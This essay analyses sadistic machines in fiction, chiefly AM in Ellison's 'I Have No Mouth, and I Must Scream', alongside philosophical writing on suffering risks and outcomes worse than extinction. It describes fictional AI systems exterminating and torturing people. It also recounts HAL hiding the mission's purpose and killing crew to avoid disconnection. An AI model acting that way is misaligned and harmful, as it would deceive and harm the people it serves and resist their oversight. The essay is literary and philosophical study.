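# Sadistic machines in fiction and the idea of outcomes worse than extinction

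## What it means for an outcome to be worse than extinction

Sadistic machines, computers that keep people alive in order to hurt them, recur in science fiction. The best known is AM, the war computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torment. Later writers imagined human minds copied onto computers and then worked, punished or tormented there, often by other people. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and researchers who study the long-term dangers of technology have discussed similar outcomes as real, though speculative, possibilities. They call the largest of these suffering risks, or s-risks.

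The stories and the research share the premise that something worse than everyone dying could happen to humanity. This premise starts from a claim about individual lives.

### Lives worse than death

To compare treatments, health economists score states of health on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, and states that people consider worse than death get negative scores. One common instrument, the EQ-5D-5L, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The lowest possible score on the German version of its scale, which *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* applied to patients with lymphoma, is −0.661. The share of states that score below zero varies with the population and the circumstances. *Does context matter?*, a choice experiment, found that 15.5 per cent of health states were rated worse than dead in Australia,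 12.2 per cent in the UK and 5.3 per cent in Ireland. When the researchers added a palliative setting, with three months to live and limited support, the shares rose to 32.5, 24.6 and 14.7 per cent.

People who are already ill make the same kind of judgement. *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, from CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2015–2016 survey in which 180 seriously ill hospital patients rated conditions on a five-point scale that began at "worse than death". More than half rated incontinence as worse than death, and more than half said the same of depending on a breathing machine, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*. Fewer than 5 per cent said so of being in a wheelchair. Almost all the clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards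 active euthanasia* regarded intractable suffering as worse than death, and every one could think of a patient who had been worse off than dead. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester calls such a life a "value-negative existence", meaning that continuing it brings more pain than any benefit could make up for.

In *Fates Worse than Death*, Ditto, Druley and colleagues asked 108 students and 109 elderly adults to rate 28 impairments. Participants gave the worst ratings to those that would interfere most with the activities they valued. This helps explain why people judge some states to be worse than death, and the explanation also fits the torments of fiction, because constant pain leaves no room for any valued activity.

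These answers are uncertain, though. AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports a study in which 50 elderly people answered two questionnaires 5 to 16 months apart, and their views of which states were worse than death were only moderately stable. *This Dead or That Dead* found that wordings that should in theory be equivalent gave substantially different results. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cautions, in discussing patients who have lost their cognitive capacities, that someone who calls a condition worse than death may not mean that a person in it would rather be dead. Respondents in these surveys did not rate torture, but many rated conditions much milder than anything AM inflicts as worse than death, and it would be odd if they rated endless torment as better than death.

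### From one life to a whole future

The value of a whole future can be calculated similarly, with extinction set at zero because there is no more happiness or suffering if nobody exists. If H is all the happiness a future would contain, S is all the suffering, and k is the weight given to a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness, then the future's value is H − kS. The future is worse than extinction when kS is greater than H.

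Most of the disagreement concerns k. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, calls k a "normative exchange rate" and gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event adds an immense amount of misery, but there are still ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering about equally will think this future vastly better than extinction, while someone who holds that no amount of happiness can make up for intense suffering will think it worse. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes views of the second kind, along with intermediate ones on which happiness can compensate for suffering, but only in much greater amounts. Whether s-risks deserve priority over other dangers also depends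 heavily on k.

Human extinction is also an imperfect zero point for comparing outcomes, because it ends human suffering but other beings may go on existing. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. If a machine killed all humans quickly and then filled the galaxy with suffering minds of its own making, the outcome would include human extinction but be worse than extinction alone.

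Some people reject the comparison because they think that even a life with a great deal of suffering is better than never existing. In their script for an animated introduction to s-risks, Liu and Writer (the latter a pen name) call this a reasonable objection, but reply that extinction need not be the alternative. They give the example of a universe of flourishing galaxies in which one galaxy is full of people in extreme suffering. Nearly everyone would agree that freeing that galaxy would be a great good. The example gives a reason to prevent vast suffering whatever one thinks of non-existence, but it doesn't show whether such suffering is worse than extinction.

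### Existential risk and suffering risk

The dominant term in this field, "existential risk," covers both extinction and outcomes worse than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A global recession is wide in scope but endurable. A fatal car crash is terminal for one person. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as a risk that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

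Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if its victims never recover, so the term covers more than death. His personal examples include a lifetime prison sentence, and permanent enslavement counts as terminal for a people. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable in his sense, because humanity could eventually rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this puts mass suffering into a lesser category whenever the species recovers.

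By the same definition, a permanent worldwide hell, a painless extinction and a comfortable civilisation that stagnates for good are all existential catastrophes. Bostrom noted that some of these outcomes might have negative value. In one scenario, a single copied mind makes itself superintelligent and remakes the world to suit its own preferences, and he remarked in parentheses that the worst version "would be worse than worthless". He also observed that his category of sudden extinction assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Extinction would not be a disaster if Silenus was right when he told King Midas, in the Greek myth, that it is better not to exist.

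A footnote in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) suggests extending the scale of severity past death to a "hellish" region, for states much worse than non-existence, but the paper does not explore the idea. It also acknowledges that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. The framework thus allows for outcomes worse than extinction but has no separate name for them. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that most writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, so everyday use of the term tends to leave these outcomes out.

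The Center on Long-Term Risk complained that the definition "lumps together" vast suffering and extinction, and its researchers promoted a separate term, "s-risk". *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), which addressed an audience new to the subject, defined this as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center's own wording compares the suffering with what one expects the future to hold, which is a harder baseline to specify. Contributors to the forum LessWrong distinguished risks that are frightening because of the bad experiences they would cause from those, like extinction, that are frightening because of the good experiences they would prevent.

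Daniel presented s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, with one exception. On some views, a universe three-quarters full of happiness and one-quarter full of suffering might count as humanity's potential fulfilled, in which case it would be a realized s-risk but not an existential catastrophe. The 10³⁵ example has the same structure.

The definition also excludes "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the story most readers would think of first. AM's treatment of its five captives is as severe as anything in fiction, and the death of everyone else makes the story's events an existential catastrophe, but the suffering of five people is nowhere near cosmic in scale. Severity is separate from scale, and fiction nearly always depicts severe suffering rather than suffering on a cosmic scale.

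### Minds that run on computers

Arguments about the scale of such outcomes usually involve copied minds. An emulation, or upload, is a working copy of a particular person's mind, run on a computer. In Bostrom's account, the computer reproduces the computations that the original brain's neurons carried out, and a successful copy keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

An emulation could be mistreated in ways that no biological person can be, because its owner could duplicate it or change the speed at which it runs. Daniel opened his talk with an example from "White Christmas", an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade copied minds to run their owners' homes. When one of them, Greta, refuses, he speeds up her time so that she lives through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

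Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans in the reachable universe, and 10⁵⁴ if future minds run mainly on computers. Bostrom was estimating how much good the future might hold, but those life-years could also contain suffering.

All this assumes that a copied mind would feel anything, which philosophers dispute. Those who accept it generally think consciousness depends on the pattern of processing in a brain, so the same pattern in silicon would produce the same experience. Opponents reply that a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, and a model of a brain in pain may contain no pain. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, but concedes that agreement is not universal. DiGiovanni, writing for the same research group, calls the position philosophically controversial. If the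 opponents are right, nobody suffers in Greta's cell, and most of the victims counted in the largest s-risk estimates would feel nothing. The objection does not apply to stories like Ellison's, where the victims have bodies.

### Five reasons for doing harm

Matt does not enjoy Greta's distress and would presumably have been glad if she had agreed at once, while AM hates its victims. The two cases may feel much the same to the victim, but they need different explanations, and five terms help to distinguish them.

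Sadism is wanting another's suffering for its own sake, as when a child pulls the legs off an insect to watch it struggle. Spite is wanting another's preferences to be frustrated, even if this also harms oneself. A husband who smashes the piano so that his wife cannot have it in the divorce is spiteful, but he fails if she does not care about the piano. Retribution is harm inflicted on someone because they supposedly deserve it. A burglary victim may want the thief to serve every day of his sentence, whether or not this prevents further burglaries.

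Instrumental harm serves some other goal. A stockman jabs a cow with an electric prod because the pain gets it up the ramp, and if a whistle worked as well, he could use that instead. An indifferent agent gives others' welfare no weight, like a builder who lays a patio over an ants' nest. Instrumental harm and indifference often occur together. Liu and Writer cite factory farms, which cause enormous suffering while producing meat, though no one aims at the suffering.

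Many researchers also expect indifference from a badly designed artificial intelligence. They call the underlying fault misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked but without any malice toward them. Misalignment means only that the system has the wrong goal. It is not a sixth motive, because a wrong goal could in principle be a cruel one.

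Stories rarely involve only one motive. AM's hatred combines a grievance against its makers with pleasure in their pain, and "White Christmas" moves from Matt's businesslike coercion to a punishment that serves no purpose. The main works from 1965 to 2025 divide roughly as follows.

| Year | Work | Who does the tormenting | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Stanisław Lem, "The Seventh Sally" | A deposed king, over a miniature artificial kingdom | Sadism and love of power; indifference in the engineer who builds it for him |
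| 1967 | Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | AM, a war computer | Retribution and sadism |
| 1990 | Dan Simmons, *The Fall of Hyperion* | The Shrike, a creature serving a machine god | Instrumental: pain as bait for a rival god |
| 2008 | Greg Egan, "Crystal Nights" | A billionaire who runs a simulated world | Instrumental: he wants to breed intelligence |
| 2010 | Iain M. Banks, *Surface Detail* | Societies that run virtual hells for their dead | Retribution, and deterrence of the living |
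| 2014 | *Black Mirror*, "White Christmas" | Matt; later, police officers | Instrumental, then retribution |
| 2017 | *Black Mirror*, "USS Callister" | A programmer, over digital copies of his colleagues | Sadism and retribution for slights |
| 2017 | *Black Mirror*, "Black Museum" | A showman and his paying visitors | Profit for him, sadism for them |
| 2021 | qntm, "Lena" | The many users of one man's brain scan | Instrumental: they want labour; indifference |
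| 2025 | *Black Mirror*, "USS Callister: Into Infinity" | The head of a games company | Instrumental: he wants to hide illegal copying |

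## AM, the computer that hates

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" first appeared in the magazine *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award the following year. The story is about 6,500 words long, and one of AM's captives narrates it.

### The story

During a third world war, the United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to run a conflict too complicated for human commanders. The computers are called AM, which stands first for Allied Mastercomputer, then for Adaptive Manipulator, and finally for Aggressive Menace. One day AM becomes conscious, and the three computers join into a single mind. It keeps the name but now takes it to mean "am", as in "I think, therefore I am". It then kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman, whom it brings down into its caverns.

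When the story opens, AM has held the five captive for 109 years. It keeps them from ageing and from killing themselves, and it has remade most of them. Benny was a brilliant theorist, handsome and gay, and is now a half-mad, ape-like creature with enormous genitals. Gorrister, once a conscientious objector full of plans, is now indifferent to everything. AM replaced Nimdok's real name with this one because it enjoys odd sounds. He wanders off alone and comes back in a terrible state. Ellen, a black woman, has sex with the four men, who by turns protect and abuse her. Ted, the narrator, is the youngest and insists that AM has left his mind alone.

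The plot follows the captives as they walk in search of food. They have not eaten for five days, and Nimdok becomes convinced that there are canned goods in the ice caverns, about a hundred miles away. AM plays with them throughout. It shows them Gorrister's corpse hanging upside down with the throat cut, and then the living Gorrister walks up and joins them. When Benny tries to climb out to the surface, AM melts his eyes. It raises a hurricane with the wings of a gigantic bird, then offers the captives bows and arrows and a water pistol to hunt the bird.

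While Ted lies unconscious, AM enters his mind as a steel pillar covered in neon letters and tells him how much it hates him. AM says that if the word "hate" appeared on every nanoangstrom of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant. The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, an essay on the story and its adaptations, reprints the speech.

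In the ice caverns the five find a heap of canned food but have nothing to open it with. Benny, mad with hunger, attacks Gorrister and begins to eat his face. Ted then sees a way out. AM can prevent suicide and keep a damaged body going indefinitely, but it cannot bring back the dead, and for a moment its attention is elsewhere. Ted takes a spear of ice and kills Benny and Gorrister. Ellen understands and kills Nimdok, and then Ted kills her. He thinks the look on her face may have been thanks, but he cannot be sure.

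AM is furious that it cannot revive them, and it makes sure that Ted, its last captive, can never kill himself. It turns him into what he calls a "great soft jelly thing", with white, fog-filled holes for eyes, useless rubbery limbs and no mouth. It also distorts his sense of time, and several hundred years may have passed by the time he tells the story. He ends it with the words of its title.

Ellison thought this ending was hopeful. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), he described the killings as "an act of great mercy" and as evidence of a spark of humanity that survives the worst conditions. According to *Created in the Image of God* (Harris-Fain, 1991), he also argued in his 1981 memoir about the story that Ted overcomes his paranoia and accepts an eternity alone to spare the others. Henningfeld (2002), in a critical essay on the story, replies that this holds only if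 Ted is sane. Ted believes for much of the journey that the other four are plotting against him, and a man in that condition might kill them for different reasons. On both readings, death is the only thing the captives have left to want, and AM devotes all its effort to withholding it.

### How Ellison wrote it, and what Frederik Pohl cut

Ellison said in one account that he wrote the story in a single night, and in another that it took him a year and a half in a series of hotel rooms. The title came from his friend William Rotsler's caption to a cartoon of a rag doll without a mouth. Drawings by Dennis Smith also helped prompt him to write it.

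Frederik Pohl, the editor of *IF*, bought the story and trimmed what he called its "difficult sections" because he feared they would upset the mothers of his younger readers. Harris-Fain compared the magazine text with four of Ellison's later books and found that Pohl had removed a reference to masturbation and every mention of Benny's homosexuality and his altered anatomy, and had softened some of Ted's abuse of Ellen. Ellison called this "Bowdlerizing" and restored the material in a collection that appeared a month later.

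The magazine version also lacked the "talk-fields", strips of punched teletype tape that interrupt the narration. They are AM's voice, and they spell out "I think, therefore I am" in English and Latin, using a real telegraph code. Printers garbled or misplaced them for twenty years, until *The Essential Ellison* (1987) got them right. Few readers can decode them, and the critic Joann Cobb pointed out that everyone else has to rely on Ted to interpret the machine. Harris-Fain goes further, arguing that AM has no mouth either, since it can only print unreadable tape and hurt people, so the title fits the torturer as well as the victim.

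Ellison went on revising, and one change bears directly on AM's motive. In the early printings Ted explains that people had allowed the machine to think but to do nothing with it. From 1979 the line reads differently: people created AM to think, and "there was nothing it could do with that creativity". The idea of AM as a thwarted creator, which many later summaries treat as the heart of the story, is much fainter in the version that won the Hugo. (Small variants can mislead. Two of Ellison's books say that Ellen had five men to herself and not four, and Harris-Fain was ready to argue that AM was the fifth until he checked other editions and asked Ellison.)

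### Why AM hates

The LitCharts study guide's *humanity vs technology* quotes the paragraph in which Ted explains why AM hates people. They had given it awareness by accident. They had built it to fight a war, so it had enormous power but no use for it once the war was over. It could not leave the rock it was built into or make anything of its own: "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." It blamed people for this and killed nearly all of them, but remained just as confined as before.

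The last stage explains why AM left survivors. Killing people had not relieved AM, so it kept five alive to punish and made their captivity resemble its own. They cannot escape or die, and they have nothing to do. AM may also be unable to die, though Harris-Fain says only that it is either unwilling or unable to destroy itself.

Ellison gave much the same explanation 46 years later. He told Toperzer that AM "can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped", and compared it to a child whose family ignores it. He said AM keeps the five "for no greater purpose than to torment them".

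Ted offers a second cause, an "innate loathing that all machines had always held" for their soft makers, but this explains very little. Harris-Fain finds it hard to imagine a toaster or a refrigerator bearing malice, and he suspects that Ted is describing his own hatred of people. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes the same phrase and calls AM's motivation the "stickiest point" in the story.

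Locke, in *I Have No Mouth & I Must Scream*, a 1998 review on Ellison's website, argues that AM hates because its makers designed it for war, and that knowing it can do nothing but hate makes the hatred worse. Ellison often made similar points. Discussing robots in another project, he said that if people are mad when they program machines, the machines will be mad too. He saw the story as a criticism of the misuse of technology, not of technology itself. In an earlier novel, from 1960, he had imagined a supercomputer much like AM that stayed benevolent because its builders gave it Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people.

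AM's war programming explains why it exterminates humanity, but does not explain well why it tortures the last five survivors for 109 years. A machine built to destroy an enemy would kill them too, and torturing them serves no military purpose. Only AM's frustration and its blame of humans give it a reason to keep anyone alive.

Even that explanation doesn't account for why AM, which can raise storms, stop people ageing and rebuild a man's body from the inside, cannot build anything to carry it out of the ground. The critic George Slusser noted that AM cannot create life, which partly explains this, but a vehicle or a distant sensor need not be alive. The story works better if AM lacks imagination rather than engineering ability, so that it could build whatever it liked but can think of nothing except torments. Ellison's 1979 wording suggests otherwise, since he described AM as creative but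 without an outlet.

Ted, whose mind AM has damaged, narrates all of this. Ellison said that Ted is psychotic and that anything he reports may be a delusion, and Henningfeld even asks whether the other four captives exist. AM's frustration does not depend entirely on Ted's word, because Ellison confirmed it in an interview. But in the same interview he said he had given AM the character of a universe that doesn't care, which hands one person a lottery win and another colon cancer. That indifference conflicts with the frustration and with the story itself, in which AM attends to the five more closely than anyone ever has. It cites the miles of its circuits to tell Ted how much it hates him, and it deliberately gives the captives canned food without a can opener.

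### What kind of motive this is

AM's first motive is retribution. It believes that humanity wronged it and deserves to suffer. But the retribution is loose, because nothing in the story connects these five people with AM's construction. Locke calls it vengeance by proxy, and Harris-Fain finds AM's choice of victims fairly arbitrary. The punishment also has no end. Unlike a judge sentencing a thief, AM never considers how much would be enough.

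AM's sadism is just as plain. It giggles when the captives have sex and laughs at them in the form of a fat woman, and the bows and the cans are practical jokes. By the time of the story, AM's pleasure may have outgrown its grievance, since a machine that only wanted justice for its imprisonment would not need jokes.

AM also shows some spite, since much of what it does is meant to frustrate particular wishes more than to cause pain. It gives hungry people food they cannot reach, and it leaves Ted wanting to scream but unable to. AM does not harm anyone for the sake of some further goal. The captives supply no labour or information, and nobody is left on the surface for their suffering to deter. AM differs in this from most of the tormentors in later fiction, who usually have such a goal.

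For a real machine to have AM's motive, several things would have to be true of it at once:

- It would need wishes that its situation blocks, and it would have to mind. A thermostat in a room with an open window goes on calling for heat, but it does not resent the window.
- It would have to blame someone. That takes a picture of its makers as people who could have acted otherwise, and then a willingness to extend the charge from a few engineers to the whole species.
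- It would have to want its victims to know. AM could presumably produce pain in people too confused to understand it, but it goes into Ted's head to explain itself, and it leaves his mind intact at the end so that he can appreciate what has happened to him.
- It would need a detailed understanding of each victim. AM takes Benny's intellect and Gorrister's convictions, which are what each man valued most.
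- The hatred would have to last. AM rewrites other minds freely but never seems to consider editing its own, though that would end its misery more surely than revenge does.

Computing power supplies none of these except perhaps the understanding of victims. A military purpose doesn't supply them either, since a targeting computer needs a list of enemies but doesn't need to hate them. The first item is the most doubtful, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine feels frustration. The answer matters less to the captives than to AM, because Ted would be no better off if a machine with no inner life behaved exactly as AM does.

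### The trouble with Ellen

Ellen is the most persistently criticized part of the story. She is the only woman and the only person of colour, and for most of the story her main role is to provide sex for the men. The entry on the story in *Short Stories for Students*, a reference work for schools, sees in her the old literary division of women into Eve and Mary, since Ted calls her both a slut and "pristine-pure". It also says that he presents her as a type defined by her sexuality, not as an individual. Even her race is easy to miss because, as The Bedlam Files notes, the only indication is one phrase about her face against the snow.

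In partial defence, Henningfeld argues that Ted's claim that Ellen enjoys having four men to herself is so unlikely in that place that readers should doubt him, and that his contempt is an early sign that AM has tampered with his mind. Harris-Fain adds that Ted's conduct contradicts his insults. He walks ahead of Ellen or behind her to take any danger that might have reached her, and at the end he chooses to free her when he could have kept her for company.

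This accounts for Ted's opinions but not for Ellison's plot. Ellison gave the only female character this role, and because only Ted speaks for her, the reader gets no other view of her inner life. Her actions are more impressive than anything Ted says about her. She grasps his plan in the middle of a fight, without a word from him, and kills Nimdok herself. Ellison maintained that she was the only really decent person of the five, who tries to ease the others' pain. A reader could infer that from the story, but only by distrusting Ted's account of her.

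### The 1995 game puts the victims on trial

Ellison disliked video games, but he co-designed one based on the story with David Sears and David Mullich, which Cyberdreams published in 1995. He worked on a manual typewriter, with Sears at a computer beside him, and also voiced AM. Sears had asked him why AM saved these people in particular, which the story never explains. SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls this the central question of the game.

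In the game, AM puts each of the five captives through a separate trial built around that captive's past. Gorrister feels guilty for having had his wife committed to a mental institution. In a scene Ellison described to Toperzer, Gorrister finds her body hanging in a freezer behind the wall of a women's lavatory, and he cannot go on until he forgives her and lifts her off the hook. Benny, a gay scientist in the original story, is now an army officer who killed his own men for falling short of his standards, and he redeems himself by dying in place of a child. Ted is a con artist who preyed on rich women. Nimdok is a Nazi doctor, and AM learned from his research how to prolong lives and reshape bodies. A gauge on the screen rises with good acts and falls with bad ones, and a high reading improves the player's chances against AM.

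Ellen is the exception because, unlike the other four, she has no wrong of her own to answer for. The game makes her an engineer and gives her a much fuller history, but the central event in that history is that a man raped her in a lift, and her trial is to face him. Ellison said he drew on what women friends had told him about getting into lifts with strangers. The scheme of guilt and redemption does not really fit her, and AM's use of the memory is plain cruelty.

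The trials change AM's motive a great deal. In the story its victims could be anybody, which is part of the horror. Once four of them have serious wrongs on their consciences, their punishment begins to look like a judicial sentence, and Nimdok at least is partly responsible for what AM is. AM is still unjust, since it designs the trials for its own amusement and expects its captives to fail. But it now acts partly as an examiner, and its victims have a way out other than death, which is to become better people.

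Ellison promised a game that nobody could win, and in 2013 he was still saying he had made one, but players can win the released version. Sears had persuaded him that purely negative endings were a bad idea. Five of the seven endings leave the last character as a mouthless blob, but in the best one the player shuts AM down and wakes 750 people who have been frozen on the Moon. The story has no frozen survivors, and its only victory is that four people escape AM by dying.

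The game sold poorly but won several awards and found a lasting audience. Nightdive Studios reissued it for Windows in 2013 and brought it to PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo Switch in March 2025.

### Other versions and descendants

John Byrne drew a comic-book version in 1994 and 1995, which Ellison disliked, complaining that the sets looked like somebody's kitchen. Mike Walker adapted the story as a play for BBC Radio 4 in 2002, with David Soul as Ted and Ellison again as AM. Toperzer remarked to Ellison that sinister computers in fiction, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, tend to be cold and distant, while his AM is passionate. Ellison said he had played it as a "malign thug", a phrase he credited to Mark Twain's description of God. Critics have long read AM as a parody of the biblical creator. Apple Books lists a new edition of *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* for pre-order,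 due on 1 September 2026, with a publisher's description that calls it "scarily relevant".

Some claims about the story's influence are weakly supported. Ellison told Toperzer that James Cameron had stolen its linked war computers for Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But D. F. Jones had already linked an American and a Soviet defence computer in his 1966 novel *Colossus*. The Bedlam Files credits Ellison with starting cyberpunk and lists Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" and Octavia Butler's "Bloodchild" among the disturbing stories that followed. Neither contains a machine that torments anyone, and their later dates are weak evidence that Ellison influenced them. Ellison's own "In Fear of K" (1975), about a quarrelling couple trapped with a monster that feeds on their fear, is more similar.

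The web series *The Amazing Digital Circus*, which began in 2023, will remind many viewers of AM. People who put on a headset become trapped in a cartoon circus, in new bodies and without their real names. An artificial ringmaster called Caine sends them on one adventure after another, and those who lose their minds turn into monsters. The resemblance is strong but does not by itself prove that AM influenced the series, because stories about people trapped inside a computer's game were already familiar. Caine's motive is also quite different from AM's. He is cheerful and eager to please, and in the first episode his guests despair because he wants to entertain them but does not understand what they need.

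## The machine as a cruel god

Science fiction treated powerful computers as gods before Ellison wrote about AM. Kurland's *The computer in science fiction* retells a joke in which the builders of the world's largest thinking machine ask it whether there is a god, and it replies that there is now. This is roughly the plot of Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which lightning then kills the man who tries to switch the machine off. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* groups Brown's computer with AM as machines that seem divine because they can take in more than any human mind. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people living underground come to worship the unthinking system that feeds and entertains them.

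AM has a god's power over its five captives, but it has no worshippers, seeks none, and issues no commandments that they could keep. Geraci, in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, argues that people in such stories feel fear and attraction together, which is how Rudolf Otto in 1917 described the experience of God. They fear something wholly alien and are attracted by the hope of being saved. AM inspires only the fear, so its caverns resemble hell more than anything else in religion.

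### Dante's hell and AM's

Most of the familiar picture of hell comes from outside the Bible. According to Danteworlds' *Dante's Hell (Overview)*, the Hebrew Bible says little about the afterlife except that the dead go down to Sheol, which may mean only the grave. *Visions of Gehenna* argues that Jerome's Latin Bible also left hell abstract, and that unofficial visions multiplied to fill the gap. Dante drew on this tradition in the early fourteenth century for his *Inferno*, in which the narrator descends through the circles of hell and sees a different punishment in each.

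*Medieval and Futuristic Hells* (Withers, 2017) argues that the *Inferno* strongly influenced Ellison's story. Ellison had claimed that he "had to go into the future to write the story", and Withers replies that he went into the medieval past. Much in the story supports this. AM's captives, like Dante's narrator, cross one underground region of horrors after another on foot. The LitCharts guide to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* notes that AM fits its punishments to the individual, as Dante's hell does, and that its presence smells of sulphur. When AM leaves Ted's mind, it murmurs "to hell with you", then adds brightly that he is already there. The endings are even more alike. In the lake of ice at the bottom of Dante's hell, Count Ugolino gnaws the head of the archbishop who starved him to death, and in AM's ice caverns the starving Benny eats Gorrister's face.

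These parallels don't prove that Ellison worked directly from Dante, since images from the *Inferno* are widely known and he also borrowed freely from other sources. The "slough of despond" that the captives cross comes from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and the giant bird from Norse myth.

The two hells also punish for different reasons. Dante matches each punishment to a sin, so a demon with a sword splits open people who split families and churches. AM matches its punishments to whatever each captive valued in himself, whether or not it was a fault. The inscription over Dante's gate attributes hell to divine justice, wisdom and love, while AM's inscription, in neon on a steel pillar, gives hate as its only motive.

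LEMDO's *Early Modern Hell* explains that early modern preachers divided hell's torments into physical and spiritual pain. In Christian teaching, the spiritual pain is chiefly the loss of God. AM inflicts plenty of physical pain, but its captives have no god they would miss. They have lost other people and their former selves instead. At the end, after Ted has killed the last of his companions, loneliness is a large part of his punishment.

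### AM as a parody of the biblical God

In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a 1974 essay in *Diogenes*, Ower reads the story as a reversal of the Book of Exodus. In Exodus, God chooses the Israelites, frees them from slavery in Egypt and feeds them in the desert with manna, a food that falls from the sky. AM has also chosen its people, but it keeps them in bondage, starves them and then sends manna that tastes of boiled urine. It appears to them as a burning bush, as God appeared to Moses. After an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, angels bring them back to the tune of "Go Down, Moses".

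Ower connects the machine's name to the burning bush, where God tells Moses that his name is "I AM THAT I AM". Ower takes this to mean that God comes from nothing else and needs nothing else, and can therefore be alone and perfectly happy. AM takes its name from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which describes a mind that is certain only of its own thinking. Such a mind can observe and manipulate the world but never join it. AM is as solitary as God but not complete, and Ower concludes that its real condition is Satan's.

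As further evidence, he notes that AM cuts out parts of its own circuitry, which he interprets as a frustrated wish to destroy itself. That seems strained, because Ted explains more plainly that AM is a perfectionist and removes parts that no longer work well.

In a 1976 essay, Charles J. Brady also based his reading on Exodus. According to Harris-Fain, Brady thought Ellison was attacking a "God-the-puppet-master." Brady considered this figure an idol, not the real God, so he saw the story as neither atheistic nor blasphemous. Harris-Fain disagrees, and he has better evidence of what Ellison meant, since Ellison told an interviewer "There is no God.... We are God." A religious reader can still take the story as Brady does, as a warning against worshipping mere power.

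Harris-Fain's own reading depends on Ellison's revisions, which made the comparison between AM and God more explicit but also rejected it more firmly. In the printings from 1979 onward, Ted says that he usually thinks of AM as "it" but sometimes as a father, "God as Daddy the Deranged", and he misquotes the Bible by calling AM "a jealous people". Harris-Fain traces the phrase to Exodus 20:5, where a jealous God punishes children for the sins of their fathers, to the third and fourth generation. The verse suits a machine that punishes five people for something their species did, though the next verse promises mercy to thousands who love God, and AM offers nothing like it. The same revision also added the line "AM wasn't God, he was a machine." Ower and Brady wrote before these changes.

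Harris-Fain sees Ted as the godlike figure in the story. Harris-Fain connects the killings in the ice cavern with Christ's saying that the greatest love is to lay down one's life for one's friends, although here the friends die and the one who loves them survives. He doesn't treat Ted as a Christ figure, because he thinks Ted's courage matters more if Ted is an ordinary, hateful, frightened man.

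Ower's essay also compares AM with HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL's designers built him to give accurate information, then ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. The conflict makes him feel something like guilt. He tries to break the radio link with Earth, kills one astronaut to conceal the attempt, and tries to kill the rest of the crew when the survivor threatens to disconnect him. Nobody had told him that disconnection was reversible. Ower argues that HAL can check his calculations but cannot examine his own emotions, because his designers gave him a personality but only a machine's means of monitoring it.

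Ower finds the same theological point in both stories, that fallen human beings who play God will produce a creature with their own faults. Human sinfulness might explain why a machine goes wrong, but it does not explain why one becomes cruel, since equally fallen makers produce both HAL and AM. AM tortures people for a century, whereas HAL panics and kills without pity for the astronauts but never wants them to suffer.

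### What AM cannot do

The main argument against calling AM a god is that it cannot revive the dead or create life. Harris-Fain points out that Ellen has had four sexual partners for 109 years and no children, though one might expect AM to want more people to torture. George Slusser had already concluded from this inability that AM is not a god, and Harris-Fain compares AM with Frankenstein's monster, who also destroys life but cannot create it. LitCharts' *god humans and free will* adds that people made AM, although gods are supposed to be the ones who make people.

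AM is not all-knowing either, since Ted's attack takes it by surprise. But it can do almost anything to a living person, so the five have little reason to care whether a theologian would call it a god.

### The problem of evil in reverse

Religious thinkers have long asked why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. An attempt to answer is called a theodicy. The difficulty, known as the problem of evil, arises because the following five claims cannot all be true:

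1. God can prevent any suffering.
2. God knows about all suffering.
3. God is perfectly good.
4. A perfectly good being prevents all the suffering it can, unless it has a good enough reason to allow it.
5. Some suffering happens for no good enough reason.

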